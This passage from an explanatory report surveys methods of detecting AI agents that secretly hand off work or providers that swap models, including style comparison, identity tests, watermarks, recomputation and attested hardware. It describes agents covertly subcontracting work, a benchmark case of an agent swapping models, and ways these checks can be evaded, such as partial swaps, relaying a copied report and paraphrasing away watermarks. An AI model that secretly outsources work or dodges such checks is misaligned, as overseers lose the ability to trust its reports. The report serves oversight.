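Desai and colleagues also asked the models who had come up with a text's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly credited a person in 99.3% of texts that combined human ideas with machine prose, but it was wrong about the source of the ideas in 10.8% of fully machine-written texts. Agents also often get ideas legitimately from the overseer's instructions or from published sources, so a human idea in an agent's report is weak evidence of a hired writer.

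Models can sometimes even name the person who wrote a text. Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews from a machine-learning conference, without a list of candidates. To do this, the model must have seen a lot of the person's writing. Claude Opus 5.5 did not identify the writer of any of the 91 stories by authors it did not know, and models probably don't know the writing of most hired freelancers either.

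Human code is harder to recognise than human prose. In *AgenTag*, Ghaleb separated agents' pull requests from people's with an F1 score of 0.89 using all the evidence, but only 0.65 using the code alone. At least 5% of the supposedly human examples were mislabelled, since they openly mentioned help from an AI tool.

### Related models and copies of the same model

An agent's overseer can avoid some of the problems that universities face. They can have the same model do the same assignment hundreds of times, with the same instructions and source material, so that differences in topic and format don't distort the comparison. The style of a fixed version of a model also doesn't develop between assignments the way a student's does.

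But an agent's style depends on more than its model. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) points out that attribution is sensitive to the prompt, the surrounding instructions and the settings used to generate text. An agent told to follow a company's style guide may write quite differently from the same agent without one. An agent may also pick up phrases from documents it reads during the job. In either case, reference samples from an ordinary chat would match its output poorly.

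Related models can be hard to separate even with good samples. Sun and colleagues' classifier was only 59.8% accurate at choosing among four sizes of the same Qwen model, compared with 25% for guessing. This matters if a provider secretly substitutes a cheaper model from the same family. Sending the model prepared questions tests for this more directly.

Models from different companies can resemble each other too. Desai and colleagues asked leading models to name the company behind texts by 34 models. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon were right for 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but no tested model was right for more than 35% of texts from the other eight companies. They usually mistook Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude, and Alibaba's Qwen models for GPT. One possible reason is distillation, in which developers train a model on another model's outputs. ATLAS correctly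 identified the "teacher" of every distilled model that Ko and colleagues tested. If an agent gave its work to a model distilled from one in its own family, the result might look like the agent's own writing.

If an agent hands work to another copy of the same model, the output will show no stylistic difference. Sun and colleagues came close to testing this by generating responses from one Llama model with different sampling methods, which control how it chooses each token. Their classifier could distinguish pairs of methods at most 59.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With identical settings and instructions, the two copies would produce the same range of texts, so neither a longer document nor a better classifier would help.

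Style comparison therefore can't detect some of the easiest hand-offs, such as those to subagents on the same model or to other copies the overseer is running. A copy with different instructions might write differently, but so would the main agent given the same instructions. The overseer has to rely on work records and messages to discover this kind of help, and should never treat a matching style as proof that the agent worked alone.

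### Running a style comparison

The overseer should first remove quotations, templates and generated code, which the agent did not compose. They should also remove names and standard signatures, which a subcontractor could easily copy. For prose, Crockett recommends keeping function words, apostrophes and hyphens, and analysing punctuation. Crockett also recommends running the comparison both with and without capital letters. Excluding topic-specific words may also help.

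The reference samples collected before the job are most useful if they also match the submission in instructions, source material, format and length. If too few do, the overseer can rerun the assignment on the same model version with outside access switched off, and also give it to other models and, if possible, to people. The overseer can then use these samples to calculate the standard deviations for Burrows's Delta and to measure how many real substitutions the test would catch.

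The overseer should set the threshold on honest work before examining the submission. To do this, they leave out one honest sample at a time, measure its distance from the rest, and choose a threshold that flags an acceptably small share. A few dozen samples are too few to estimate a low false-positive rate. Even with 300 honest samples, if the threshold flags 3, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9%. The overseer should then check the threshold on fresh honest samples, because a threshold tends to perform better on the samples used to choose it than on new work.

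Comparing sections of the same document can also help, since an agent may have handed off only part of it. Crockett notes that essay mills sometimes split a long job among several writers, which leaves changes of style in the finished work. But short sections give less reliable results, and testing many of them makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 sections and a 1% false-positive rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm in an honest report would be about 18% if the results were independent. The overseer should therefore set a separate threshold for the most unusual section, using honest reports divided in the same way.

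If the submission crosses the threshold, the overseer should look for an innocent cause, such as a changed instruction, a model update or a long passage adapted from a permitted source. They can then trace the unusual passages through the work records and ask the agent how it produced them. If the style closely matches another model's, the overseer can also search the logs for that provider's addresses and charges.

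## Testing which model is answering

An overseer who can send new prompts to a system can run an identity test, which uses the answers to judge whether the system responds as the claimed model does. The overseer can choose prompts that bring out the differences between models and repeat them as often as they like, whereas a style comparison is limited to the text the agent submitted. Identity tests are mainly used to catch providers that sell one model and serve another, but an overseer can also use them on an approved helper or the agent itself.

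### The null hypothesis and the reference

Language models choose their words partly at random, so one model can answer the same prompt in many ways. Because a single answer is weak evidence of which model wrote it, identity tests compare how often each kind of answer comes up. The null hypothesis, the assumption being tested, is that the suspect system and the claimed model produce each answer with the same frequency. The test measures the gap between two sets of answers and estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. If the estimate is below a chosen level, usually 5%, the test rejects the null hypothesis.

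One of the two sets of answers has to come from a trusted reference, a copy of the claimed model that the overseer has good reason to think is genuine. The overseer can run the model themselves if its weights are downloadable. If the model is proprietary, they need the developer's own API, which lets them check a reseller but not the developer. They can at least use the dated answers collected before the job to check whether the developer has changed the model since.

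A rejection means that the two systems behave differently, but it doesn't prove that a different model is answering. The provider may instead have quantised the original model (stored its weights as less precise numbers to save money), trained it further, added hidden instructions or changed the settings that control randomness. A failure to reject may only mean that the overseer collected too few answers. The key measure is the test's power, the chance that it rejects when the two systems differ.

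### Comparing the text of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) turned this idea into a practical audit. The test counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character. If answers from the same source match each other more than answers from different sources do, the sources probably differ. With 25 prompts and ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and otherwise altered versions of five models. In a harder setting, it detected every swap between unrelated models and about three-quarters of swaps within the Llama family.

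Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial endpoints in summer 2024, counting each model offered by each provider as one endpoint. The endpoints covered four of Meta's Llama models and nine providers, and each audit cost less than a dollar. The test flagged 11 of the 31, and some differed greatly from Meta's originals. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The test can't show what caused such a difference, and only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could alter a model's answers.

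A provider might notice someone sending the same prompt ten times, and serve that person the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the suspect, so it can use ordinary-looking questions. For each prompt, the overseer also gets 100 answers from their own copy of the model, scores all 101 by how predictable their words are to that model, and notes where the suspect's answer ranks. If the two models are the same, the ranks from many prompts should spread out evenly, so bunched ranks are evidence that the models differ.

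The rank test usually had more power than the character-matching test, but neither could reliably detect mild quantisation in two of the three models that Zhu and colleagues tried. The rank test also requires downloadable weights. Small formatting differences can distort text comparison. The character-matching test rejected one provider's Mistral model every time because each answer was missing a space at the start. When Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%.

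An overseer who has found a difference may want to know which model is answering. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) trained a classifier to identify a model from its answers to eight prompts. The prompts include questions about the model's maker, requests it should refuse and sentences that mix languages. The classifier was more than 95% accurate among 42 model versions, even when the models had different instructions and settings. It can identify a model only if it already has examples of that model's answers.

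### AgentProv

Tests that compare a model's text work poorly on agents, because some services return only an agent's tool calls and providers often add hidden instructions that change a model's wording. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares which tools a model chooses. When several tools would do the job equally well, models tend to have stable preferences among them, which they acquire in training.

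Each AgentProv template consists of a plain request and a few equivalent tools. In one, the request is to send a short greeting to an email address, and the tools are a Gmail tool, an Outlook tool and a generic mail tool, all with identical descriptions. The test shuffles the tools each time, so a habit of picking the first one doesn't affect the result. A response with no tool call, or a garbled one, counts as a separate choice. The standard audit uses 20 templates and collects 50 responses to each, for a total of 1,000 per system.

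Here are invented results for the email template:

| Tool | Reference | Suspect | Difference in frequency | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 35 of 50 (0.7) | 15 of 50 (0.3) | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Outlook | 10 of 50 (0.2) | 25 of 50 (0.5) | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Generic mail | 5 of 50 (0.1) | 10 of 50 (0.2) | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The squared differences sum to 0.26. AgentProv calculates frequencies as shares of all 1,000 responses, so each difference shrinks by a factor of 20 and its square by a factor of 400. This template therefore adds 0.26/400 = 0.00065 to the test statistic, which is the sum over all 20 templates.

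AgentProv uses a permutation test to check whether the total is larger than chance would produce. If both systems are the same model (the null hypothesis), the labels "reference" and "suspect" are interchangeable. The test pools the 100 responses to each template, splits them at random into two groups of 50, and recalculates the total. It repeats this 1,000 times and rejects the null hypothesis if the real total is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones.

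In the email example, shuffling would give a sum of about 0.024 on average, so the observed 0.26 is about eleven times the value expected by chance. One template like this may still not be enough to reject the null hypothesis, because the test uses the total across all 20 templates and the other 19 add noise.

Wang and colleagues compared all 630 possible pairs of 36 models with downloadable weights. AgentProv distinguished the models in every pair and raised no false alarms when it compared a model with itself. It also distinguished all 36 pairs among nine OpenAI models. The two text tests also distinguished all 630 pairs, so AgentProv's advantage over them is not that it catches more swaps.

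AgentProv's advantage is that it raises fewer false alarms. Wang and colleagues took five small models and changed only the system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider can place before a user's request. They tried a single space, a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens, and the sentence "You are a helpful assistant." Since the models were unchanged, every rejection was a mistake. AgentProv wrongly rejected the model in one of 15 trials, compared with ten for the character-matching test and eight for the rank test. The single space alone made the character-matching test reject three of the five models.

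These samples are small. One false alarm in 15 independent trials would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate from about 0.2% to 32%, and these trials were not independent because they involved only five models. In a further trial, more relevant to agents, the researchers added the kind of instructions that agent software uses. AgentProv then wrongly rejected two of six models, the character-matching test four, and the rank test all six. This is another reason to collect reference answers with the agent's own software and instructions.

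It is hard to tell which test is right on commercial endpoints. Wang and colleagues audited nine endpoints through OpenRouter, a service that resells many companies' models. AgentProv accepted seven, the rank test two and the character-matching test one. AgentProv may have correctly ignored harmless changes or missed real ones, and no one outside the providers knows which.

The researchers had one independent clue, the provider's count of input tokens. An overseer can compare this count with the number that the model's official format would produce, and extra tokens suggest hidden instructions. Five of the nine endpoints had extra tokens, and AgentProv accepted four of those five, as one would expect if hidden instructions were misleading the text tests. But AgentProv also accepted an endpoint for Qwen3-8B that had no extra tokens and that both text tests rejected, so it may have missed a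 substituted model.

A provider could also try to cheat by having a weaker model imitate the genuine one. Telling the weaker model to copy the genuine one's choices didn't fool AgentProv, even when the instructions included examples. Training a small Qwen model on a larger one's choices fooled the test on the templates used in training, but the test still caught the imitation on 12 new templates. An overseer should therefore keep some templates private and replace them regularly, which is affordable because a full audit costs well under a dollar.

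### Resold access to proprietary models

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often to people in countries where the developers don't sell it. By following web addresses in researchers' published code, they found 17 such services, used in 187 academic papers. They reported that 45.8% of the endpoints they tested failed an identity check, which is now the most quoted figure on model substitution.

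Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed, meaning that LLMmap, extended to cover newer models, matched their answers to a model other than the one advertised. The researchers chose three of the 17 services for their popularity, accessibility and range of models, and tested eight models on each between September and December 2025. The result covers only three unofficial resellers over a few months, so it can't be applied to developers' own APIs or to established cloud platforms.

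Only four of the 11 endpoints that failed matched another developer's model, including two sold as GPT-5 that matched GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model with downloadable weights. The other seven matched a different model from the same developer. Two of these were sold as "mini" models but matched the full-size version. A seller would normally lose money on that swap, so those two look more like errors in the test than fraud.

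In the GPT-5 cases, the two endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a set of competition mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this gap is much smaller than would be expected if a model of GLM's size had answered. Either the fingerprint was wrong or the services sent only some requests to the cheaper GLM model.

The 11 failures are unlikely to all be false alarms. Zhang and colleagues tried both tests on six endpoints they built themselves, three honest and three with a known substitute. LLMmap wrongly failed the honest endpoints 3% of the time and missed 5% of the substitutions. The character-matching test wrongly failed honest endpoints 4.7% of the time and missed 18.7% of the substitutions. At a 3% false-alarm rate, fewer than one of 24 honest endpoints would fail on average. The false-alarm rate may be higher for shadow APIs, since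 they may alter requests in ways the test endpoints did not.

All three services' Gemini 2.5 Flash endpoints passed the identity test, but they scored about 37% on medical exam questions, compared with 84% for the official version. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have turned off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. An overseer who cares about quality should therefore run an ordinary performance test alongside the identity test.

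### Providers that swap only some requests

A dishonest provider can substitute another model for only some requests. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested several audits against providers that try to avoid detection. When a quantised version of a large Llama model answered 20% of requests, the character-matching test detected a substitution about 5% of the time, the same rate as when there was none. Text classifiers distinguished quantised models from the originals no better than chance, even with 10,000 training examples of each. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

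Two apparently simple methods also failed. The first is to turn off randomness and check whether the provider's answers exactly match those from a genuine copy of the model. Cai and colleagues tried this with 100 questions and two models, and no provider's answers ever fully matched those from their own copy, probably because of differences in hardware and software. They had more success comparing log probabilities, the numerical likelihoods a model assigns to its tokens, but many providers don't reveal these. A later version of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* concludes that ordinary variation in commercial systems defeats this method too and that software-only audits are "fundamentally unreliable". It recommends trusted hardware that can certify which model is running.

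AgentProv has the same weakness. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues mixed genuine responses with those of a cheaper model. For one pair of OpenAI models, the test stopped rejecting the mixture when the genuine model answered 40% of requests. For another pair, it stopped at 50%.

Partial swaps are harder to detect because the test relies on squared differences in tool frequencies. If the genuine model answers half the requests, the differences are half as large as in a complete swap, so the squared differences are a quarter as large. If it answers 90%, the squared distance is only 1% as large, while the noise is about the same for a given number of responses. Since that noise is inversely proportional to the number of responses, an overseer would need roughly 100 times as many responses to have the same chance of catching a 10% swap as a complete one.

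Newer tests avoid some of this loss by looking for individual odd answers instead of a shift in the average. *API-TAIL* (2026) scores how unlikely each answer is under the claimed model. It adjusts the scores for anything that shifts the whole batch, since an honest provider's settings affect every answer, and then counts the answers that still stand out.

With 10% of 200 requests swapped to another model, API-TAIL's power against the main substitutes ranged from 0.33 to 1.00. The character-matching and rank tests had no power in the cases where the researchers compared the tests, partly because they had calibrated every test to tolerate a wide range of honest settings. But when an earlier version of the same Qwen model, served from its developer's platform, answered a quarter of ordinary requests, API-TAIL caught it only 7% of the time.

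Testers can also ask for random numbers or strings, because models differ in what they produce when asked to be random. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) introduces a test called IRIS that uses these differences. When 30% of requests went to a substitute model, IRIS detected the swap 85% of the time, with a false-positive rate of 1.7%. It could also estimate the share of swapped requests to within four percentage points if it already had samples from the substitute. The 85% figure includes only pairs of models that preliminary tests had shown to be sufficiently different.

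Questions about obscure facts can also distinguish models, since each model has different gaps in its knowledge. *KBF* (2026) uses questions that the claimed model answers consistently but a cheaper one may not. The test detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a provider money, and it raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. But 16 comparisons is a small sample. A test with a 15% false-positive rate would still raise no false alarms in 16 comparisons about 7% of the time.

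### Asking a model its name

Asking a system to identify its model is simpler than statistical testing but unreliable, because a model learns its name from training, which often includes text by or about other models. Pasquini and colleagues found that OpenChat, an independent model, identified itself as ChatGPT, and that one of Microsoft's Phi models identified itself as GPT-4. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer at least once, most often OpenAI. *STEMMA* (2026) reports a similar pattern under adversarial questioning, where models that gave a false identity mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google as their developer.

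Some models are better at identifying themselves. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which researchers presented four reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with false identities. The models gave the right family name in 314 of 320 trials, but none gave its exact model name. Knowing the family doesn't help much if a provider has swapped a large model for a smaller one in the same family. When Cai and colleagues asked models about details such as their size or whether they were quantised, fewer than 5% of the answers were right.

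A deceptive provider can also tell the model what to say about its identity. When Cai and colleagues gave Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models a system prompt saying that they were LLaMA, made by Meta, the models identified themselves correctly far less often. A few answers contradicted the prompt, such as one in which a Mistral model said that Mistral AI had trained it, and a slip like that would be a useful lead. The model name that a provider returns with each answer isn't independent evidence either, because the provider can set it to anything.

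A model's wrong answers about its identity can still help identify it if they are consistent. Pasquini and colleagues found "Who created you?" to be the most effective of their identity questions, because each model tends to give its own characteristic reply. The overseer should compare the reply with the reference model's and ignore whether it is correct.

Models are also poor at recognising their own writing. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models tried to identify which of ten models had written a text, and did about as well as random guessing. Several almost never named themselves. An agent that wrongly claims or denies having written a passage may therefore not be trying to deceive.

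### Standing swaps and occasional hand-offs

Identity tests work well when the wrong model answers all or most requests, as when a provider quietly serves a cheaper model. They also work well on an agent set up to forward everything it receives to an outside model, since it would forward the test prompts too. An overseer can also use these tests to check that a helper on the approved list is the model its provider claims.

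These tests are a poor way to catch an occasional hand-off. Suppose an agent does its own work on Monday, has another model write a report on Tuesday, and answers 1,000 test prompts itself on Wednesday. The null hypothesis, that the assigned model is answering the prompts, is then true, and the test should accept it however many prompts the overseer sends.

An agent that hands off work only when it is stuck will answer the test prompts itself, since choosing between two calendar tools will not get it stuck. A larger sample would help with a provider that diverts a random 10% of requests, because some of the test prompts would then reach the substitute, but it won't help with this kind of agent. Similarly, an identity check at an exam can catch someone sitting it in a student's place, but it can't show who wrote the essay that the student submitted last week.

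Like a style comparison, an identity test also can't detect a hand-off to another copy of the agent's model.

In PostTrainBench the submitted product was itself a model, so an overseer could test its identity. A digital fingerprint would have been enough to catch Kimi K2.5's swap, but not if the agent had first trained the official model a little further. In that case the overseer would need to find out which model the submission came from, which is difficult. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reports that LLMmap ranked the right parent first for only 5 of 22 modified models, and in its top three for 11.

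To detect a standing swap, the overseer should send test prompts through the same account, address and software as the agent's real work, and spread them over the whole job because a provider can change models at any time. Frequent testing makes a false alarm more likely, so the overseer should repeat any failed test with fresh prompts and check for hidden instructions before accusing the provider.

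## Watermarks and computational proof of origin

Style comparisons and identity tests rely on traits that a model acquired unintentionally in training. A provider can deliberately create stronger evidence while the model is running by adding a hidden statistical pattern to the text, keeping the data needed to repeat the computation, or using a processor that signs a statement of what it ran.

### How a watermark works

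A language model often has several suitable candidates for its next token. A watermark uses a secret key to influence which one the model picks, leaving a pattern that readers can't see but a detector with the key can measure. Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) traces the idea to a method that researchers published in 2023.

The green-list watermark, a simple version, uses the key and the preceding token to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list, then makes the model somewhat more likely to choose a green token. The lists change at every step, so no word is always green. To check a text, the detector rebuilds each list from the key and counts the green tokens.

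The detection score is the number of standard deviations by which this count exceeds what chance would produce:

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a 200-token passage contains 130 green tokens. An unmarked passage of that length would contain about 100 on average, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07, so z = 30 / 7.07 = 4.2. About 1 in 75,000 unmarked passages would contain at least 130 green tokens. If a 20-token passage has the same share of green tokens, 13, z is only 1.3, and about 13% of unmarked passages would contain at least that many.

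Editing weakens the signal quickly because each list depends on the token before it, so replacing one token also changes the next token's list. If someone replaces a quarter of the 200 tokens at random, only about 56% of the tokens are both unchanged and preceded by an unchanged token. The expected surplus of green tokens drops from 30 to about 17, and z falls to 2.4, a score that roughly 1% of unmarked passages would reach.

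According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Claude's watermark is a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text and does not favour a list of words. A model normally uses a random number to choose between suitable words, and the watermark derives that number from the key and the last few words. It has no effect when only one word is right, so code carries less of the watermark than most prose does, and much of what code does carry may be in the comments.

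### Who marks text and who can check it

Text watermarks became common in 2026 because the EU's AI Act requires providers to make generated text identifiable by machine. The accompanying code of practice calls for watermarks on free-form text longer than 200 tokens, according to the law firm Freshfields, so a short function or message may not have one.

Anthropic marks text from its current models worldwide, including text from its API, its coding tool and other companies' cloud platforms. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists some older models whose marks may be unreliable when a customer changes the randomness settings. The detector is in private preview for organisations such as regulators, independent researchers and universities, and for selected companies that have to check their own Claude output.

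OpenAI announced its watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU within weeks. API customers anywhere can switch the mark on for some models, but it is off by default. Only approved researchers and expert organisations can use the detector. Every reports that Google has marked Gemini's text since 2024. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) describes a detection website that Google opened to everyone in October 2026, but the site checks images, video and audio.

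Most overseers can't yet check a suspicious report for another company's watermark. Overseers who are able to check need a separate detector for each provider, because each provider has its own key.

### What a mark reveals about a hand-off

If a report from a Claude agent carries OpenAI's watermark, an OpenAI model probably wrote or processed some of it. But the agent may not have handed off any work, since it could have quoted a watermarked document that the overseer supplied. Anthropic warns that a watermark doesn't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it.

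The absence of another company's watermark is weak evidence that the agent worked alone. At a target false-positive rate of 1%, OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token passages. Rijo reports that detection was substantially lower in mathematics and that it fell to 17% after a quarter of the words were edited. Anthropic had published no error rates by mid-August 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). When an agent calls an OpenAI model through the API, as GPT-5.1 Codex Max did in PostTrainBench, the output also has no watermark unless the account holder has asked for one.

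The overseer may learn more by looking for the agent's own watermark. If the agent's model watermarks everything it writes, a long prose report without the watermark probably came from somewhere else. This could reveal a human subcontractor, whose work carries no watermark. The overseer should first run the detector on the reference samples to find out how often it misses the watermark in work the agent did itself. A company that runs its own model can add a watermark with the software described in Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text*.

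Watermarks are little help when an agent hands work to another model from the same provider. As Cai and colleagues point out, a provider may use one watermark for several models, so the watermark can't show which of them wrote the text.

### Recomputing the output

A verifier with a trusted copy of the model can check a disputed output directly. The verifier feeds the recorded input and output into the copy and, at each position, compares the recorded token with the one the model would have chosen. Unlike an identity test, this check needs no new prompts.

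The main difficulty is that computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the processor, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with randomness turned off and produced 80 different answers. Because of this variation, a verifier who demanded an exact match would accuse honest providers.

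Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, measures how far each recorded token is from the verifier's choice. Many systems choose a token by giving every candidate a score, adding a random number to each, and taking the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always generates the same sequence. A verifier who knows the seed can reproduce them, so the tokens from an honest run should differ from the verifier's only because of rounding.

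Suppose the verifier's highest total is 9.31 for "grey", but the record contains "overcast", which has a total of 9.29. The gap is only 0.02, so a rounding difference could easily have reversed the order. If the record instead contains "damp", with a total of 6.11, the gap is 3.20, which is much harder to explain by rounding. When the tokens match, the gap is zero. The method caps very large gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens, and compares the result with the range from honest runs on different machines.

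Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with up to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens per configuration. More than 98% of honest tokens matched exactly. The method detected heavy (4-bit) quantisation with an AUC above 0.999 from 300 tokens. AUC measures how well a test separates two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. They counted only thresholds that would flag at most 1% of honest batches.

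Smaller changes took more text to detect. Detecting lower precision in the model's working memory typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The standard score couldn't reliably detect a slight increase in randomness in the largest model when honest runs came from several kinds of machine. Using the same hardware and software as the provider solved this.

The method also detected a wrong seed from 100 to 500 tokens. This is useful for detecting hand-offs to another copy of the agent's model, which style comparisons and identity tests would miss. If someone inserted the copy's text and claimed that the agent generated it, the text would probably not fit the recorded seed and input.

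Recomputation takes little compute. The provider only has to keep the seed, and the verifier can process the whole text at once, which is often three to five times faster than generating it. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of generating text at a few dollars per million tokens. An overseer can also check just a random sample of responses. If a provider diverts 10% of requests, a random sample of 30 responses will include at least one diverted response about 96% of the time. With that many checks, though, the false-positive rate for each response has to be well below 1%.

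The method requires the model's weights, so only the developer can use it on a proprietary model. It also requires the provider to reveal its seeds and its procedure for choosing tokens. An outside verifier can avoid the second requirement by requesting answers with randomness turned off, but a dishonest provider could serve the genuine model only for those requests.

Some serving software can now remove the rounding differences. *LLM-42* (2026) notes that two popular systems, vLLM and SGLang, have adopted calculations whose order doesn't depend on what else the server is doing. *MarginGate* (2026) repeats the calculation only where two tokens are nearly tied. With randomness off, it produced identical output by rechecking 15% to 19% of the steps. On fixed hardware and software, a verifier could then check for an exact match.

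A faster check compares the model's internal activations, the numbers it calculates to produce each token. Karvonen and colleagues' version detected 4-bit quantisation from two tokens. However, a provider could take text from anywhere, run it through the genuine model and record the right activations. The check proves only that the model processed the text, so it is a poor way to rule out that another model or a person wrote it.

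### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider prove that it ran a particular calculation without revealing the model's weights. This would suit proprietary models, but it is extremely slow. One system that Karvonen and colleagues describe needed 986 seconds to prepare and 803 seconds to prove each step of a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 41 days.

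*IMMACULATE* (2026) reduces the computation needed by having the provider prove only a random sample of answers. The provider first publishes a digital fingerprint of its model, which commits it to that model without revealing the weights. With each answer, it also commits to a record of the model's scores, which takes about one kilobyte of storage per token. The auditor reveals who they are and demands a proof only after the provider has made these commitments. The provider can't reserve the genuine model for audits, because it doesn't know which answers it will have to prove. This works well against a provider that routinely substitutes a cheaper model, but a disputed report may not be in the sample.

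### Attested hardware

A processor can vouch for the computation at much lower cost. The usual design is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that the machine's owner can't secretly alter. A check has four steps:

1. The developer or an independent reviewer publishes fingerprints of the approved model and the code that runs it.
2. The processor calculates fingerprints of what it has actually loaded.
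3. It signs them with a key that its manufacturer certifies. This signed statement is an attestation.
4. The overseer checks the signature, compares the fingerprints, and confirms that the answer came from the same protected session.

Cai and colleagues recommend this approach over software-only audits. They tested it and found "only a modest performance overhead". The overseer doesn't need to have the model's weights or run a second copy of the model. The larger drawback is that the provider has to use suitable processors and redesign its service around them.

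Nvidia sells AI processors that support attestation. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, is a prominent deployment of attestation, in which a device sends data only to servers that prove they are running publicly logged software. Apple designed it to protect users' privacy, however. To verify an agent's model, an overseer needs a provider that attests to the model as well as the software.

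If the approved code can forward a request to another company, the processor will still produce a valid attestation that it ran that code. Someone therefore has to inspect the code. The overseer also has to trust the manufacturer to keep its signing keys safe.

### The relay problem

Suppose an overseer asks an agent for a market report. The agent sends the assignment to another company's model and receives a finished 2,000-token report as a tool result. It then writes the report out again, word for word, and submits it.

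When an agent's model copies out a subcontractor's finished report, every token of the submission comes from that model. With the report in its context, the model is almost certain to choose each next word of it. A verifier who reruns the model on the recorded input will therefore find that the tokens match, and an attestation will correctly show that the approved model ran. The submission passes both checks even though the subcontractor did the work. Similarly, a handwriting expert could confirm that a student wrote out every word of an essay, even if the student copied it from one they had bought.

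The result changes if the verifier uses a different input. If the verifier supplied only the overseer's assignment, the model would almost certainly write a different report, and recomputation would fail. But an honest agent would also fail if its report drew on web pages and files that the verifier left out. The verifier needs the complete input and has to establish where each part came from.

For every call to the model, the proof should cover the standing instructions, the overseer's messages, the files the agent read, all tool results, messages from subagents, and any summaries that replaced earlier context. Each item should link to a signed record of its source. For a tool result, software that the agent can't alter should record the request, the address that received it and the exact response. The overseer also has to confirm that the submitted file matches the verified output, since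 someone could substitute a different file afterwards.

With all this, the overseer can trace the report's passages to the tool result and find the request that produced it. Recomputation also makes the record harder to falsify. If the agent deleted the subcontractor's answer from its trajectory, the model would be unlikely to produce those 2,000 tokens from what remained, so the check should fail. Karvonen and colleagues did not test this use. Their method takes the input as given and checks only the output.

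A complete proof can't establish who wrote the text that a tool returned. For example, the agent could receive a hired person's report through a shared folder, and the record would show only that the agent opened a file, so the overseer would have to investigate the folder.

A subcontractor's watermark may survive a relay that the other checks miss. When an agent copies text exactly, it has almost no choice of words, so its own watermark has little effect, and the subcontractor's watermark stays in the text. Paraphrasing would weaken the subcontractor's watermark and add the agent's.

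| Method | What it can prove | Access needed | Who must cooperate | Result if the agent copies a finished answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | A provider's model probably wrote or processed some of the text | The text and that provider's detector | The provider whose mark the overseer is looking for | May reveal the subcontractor's mark |
| Recomputation | The claimed model would plausibly produce this output from this input | Weights, full input, output, settings and usually the seed | The agent's provider, and the developer if the weights are private | Passes unless the input is incomplete |
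| Attested hardware | An approved model and code ran in a protected session | Signed statement and trusted fingerprints | The provider, processor manufacturer and whoever approves the code | Passes |

For an agent with downloadable weights, recomputation is the most practical choice, because the overseer can run the model themselves and keep the inputs and seeds. For a proprietary agent, the overseer should ask the provider for attestation or for recomputation of a disputed job. In both cases, the overseer should secure the tool records first, because without them they can't tell an agent that wrote a report from one that copied it.

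## Questioning the agent and having it redo the work alone

When the records don't show who did the work, the overseer can question the agent about it or watch it do similar work. Universities use both methods with students. A student under suspicion may have to answer questions about the submitted work in an oral exam, called a viva, and a lecturer may compare the student's essay with what they write in a supervised exam.

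### Vivas and authorship quizzes

Someone who writes an essay knows things that aren't in it, such as why they chose one source over another, which argument they dropped and where they got stuck. A student who bought the essay has only the finished text, so the most useful questions in an oral exam are about what the text leaves out. This assumes that honest authors remember such things and that buyers can't invent them convincingly.

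*How well do students know their writing?* (Quesnel and Stoesz, 2025) studied Auth+, software that replaces the examiner with an automatic quiz. A computer science lecturer in Canada had 51 students upload three assignments each, and 24 of the students agreed to take part in the study. In about three minutes, students had to pick out their own sentences from among their classmates', tell their sentences from altered versions, and fill in words missing from their text. The software flagged anyone who scored below 75%.

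On the final paper, nine of the 23 students with reported scores fell below that mark. Nobody established whether any of them had cheated, so the study gives no false-positive rate. But the volunteers knew the study was about contract cheating, which probably deterred cheats from volunteering. If all 23 were honest, the quiz wrongly flagged 39% of them.

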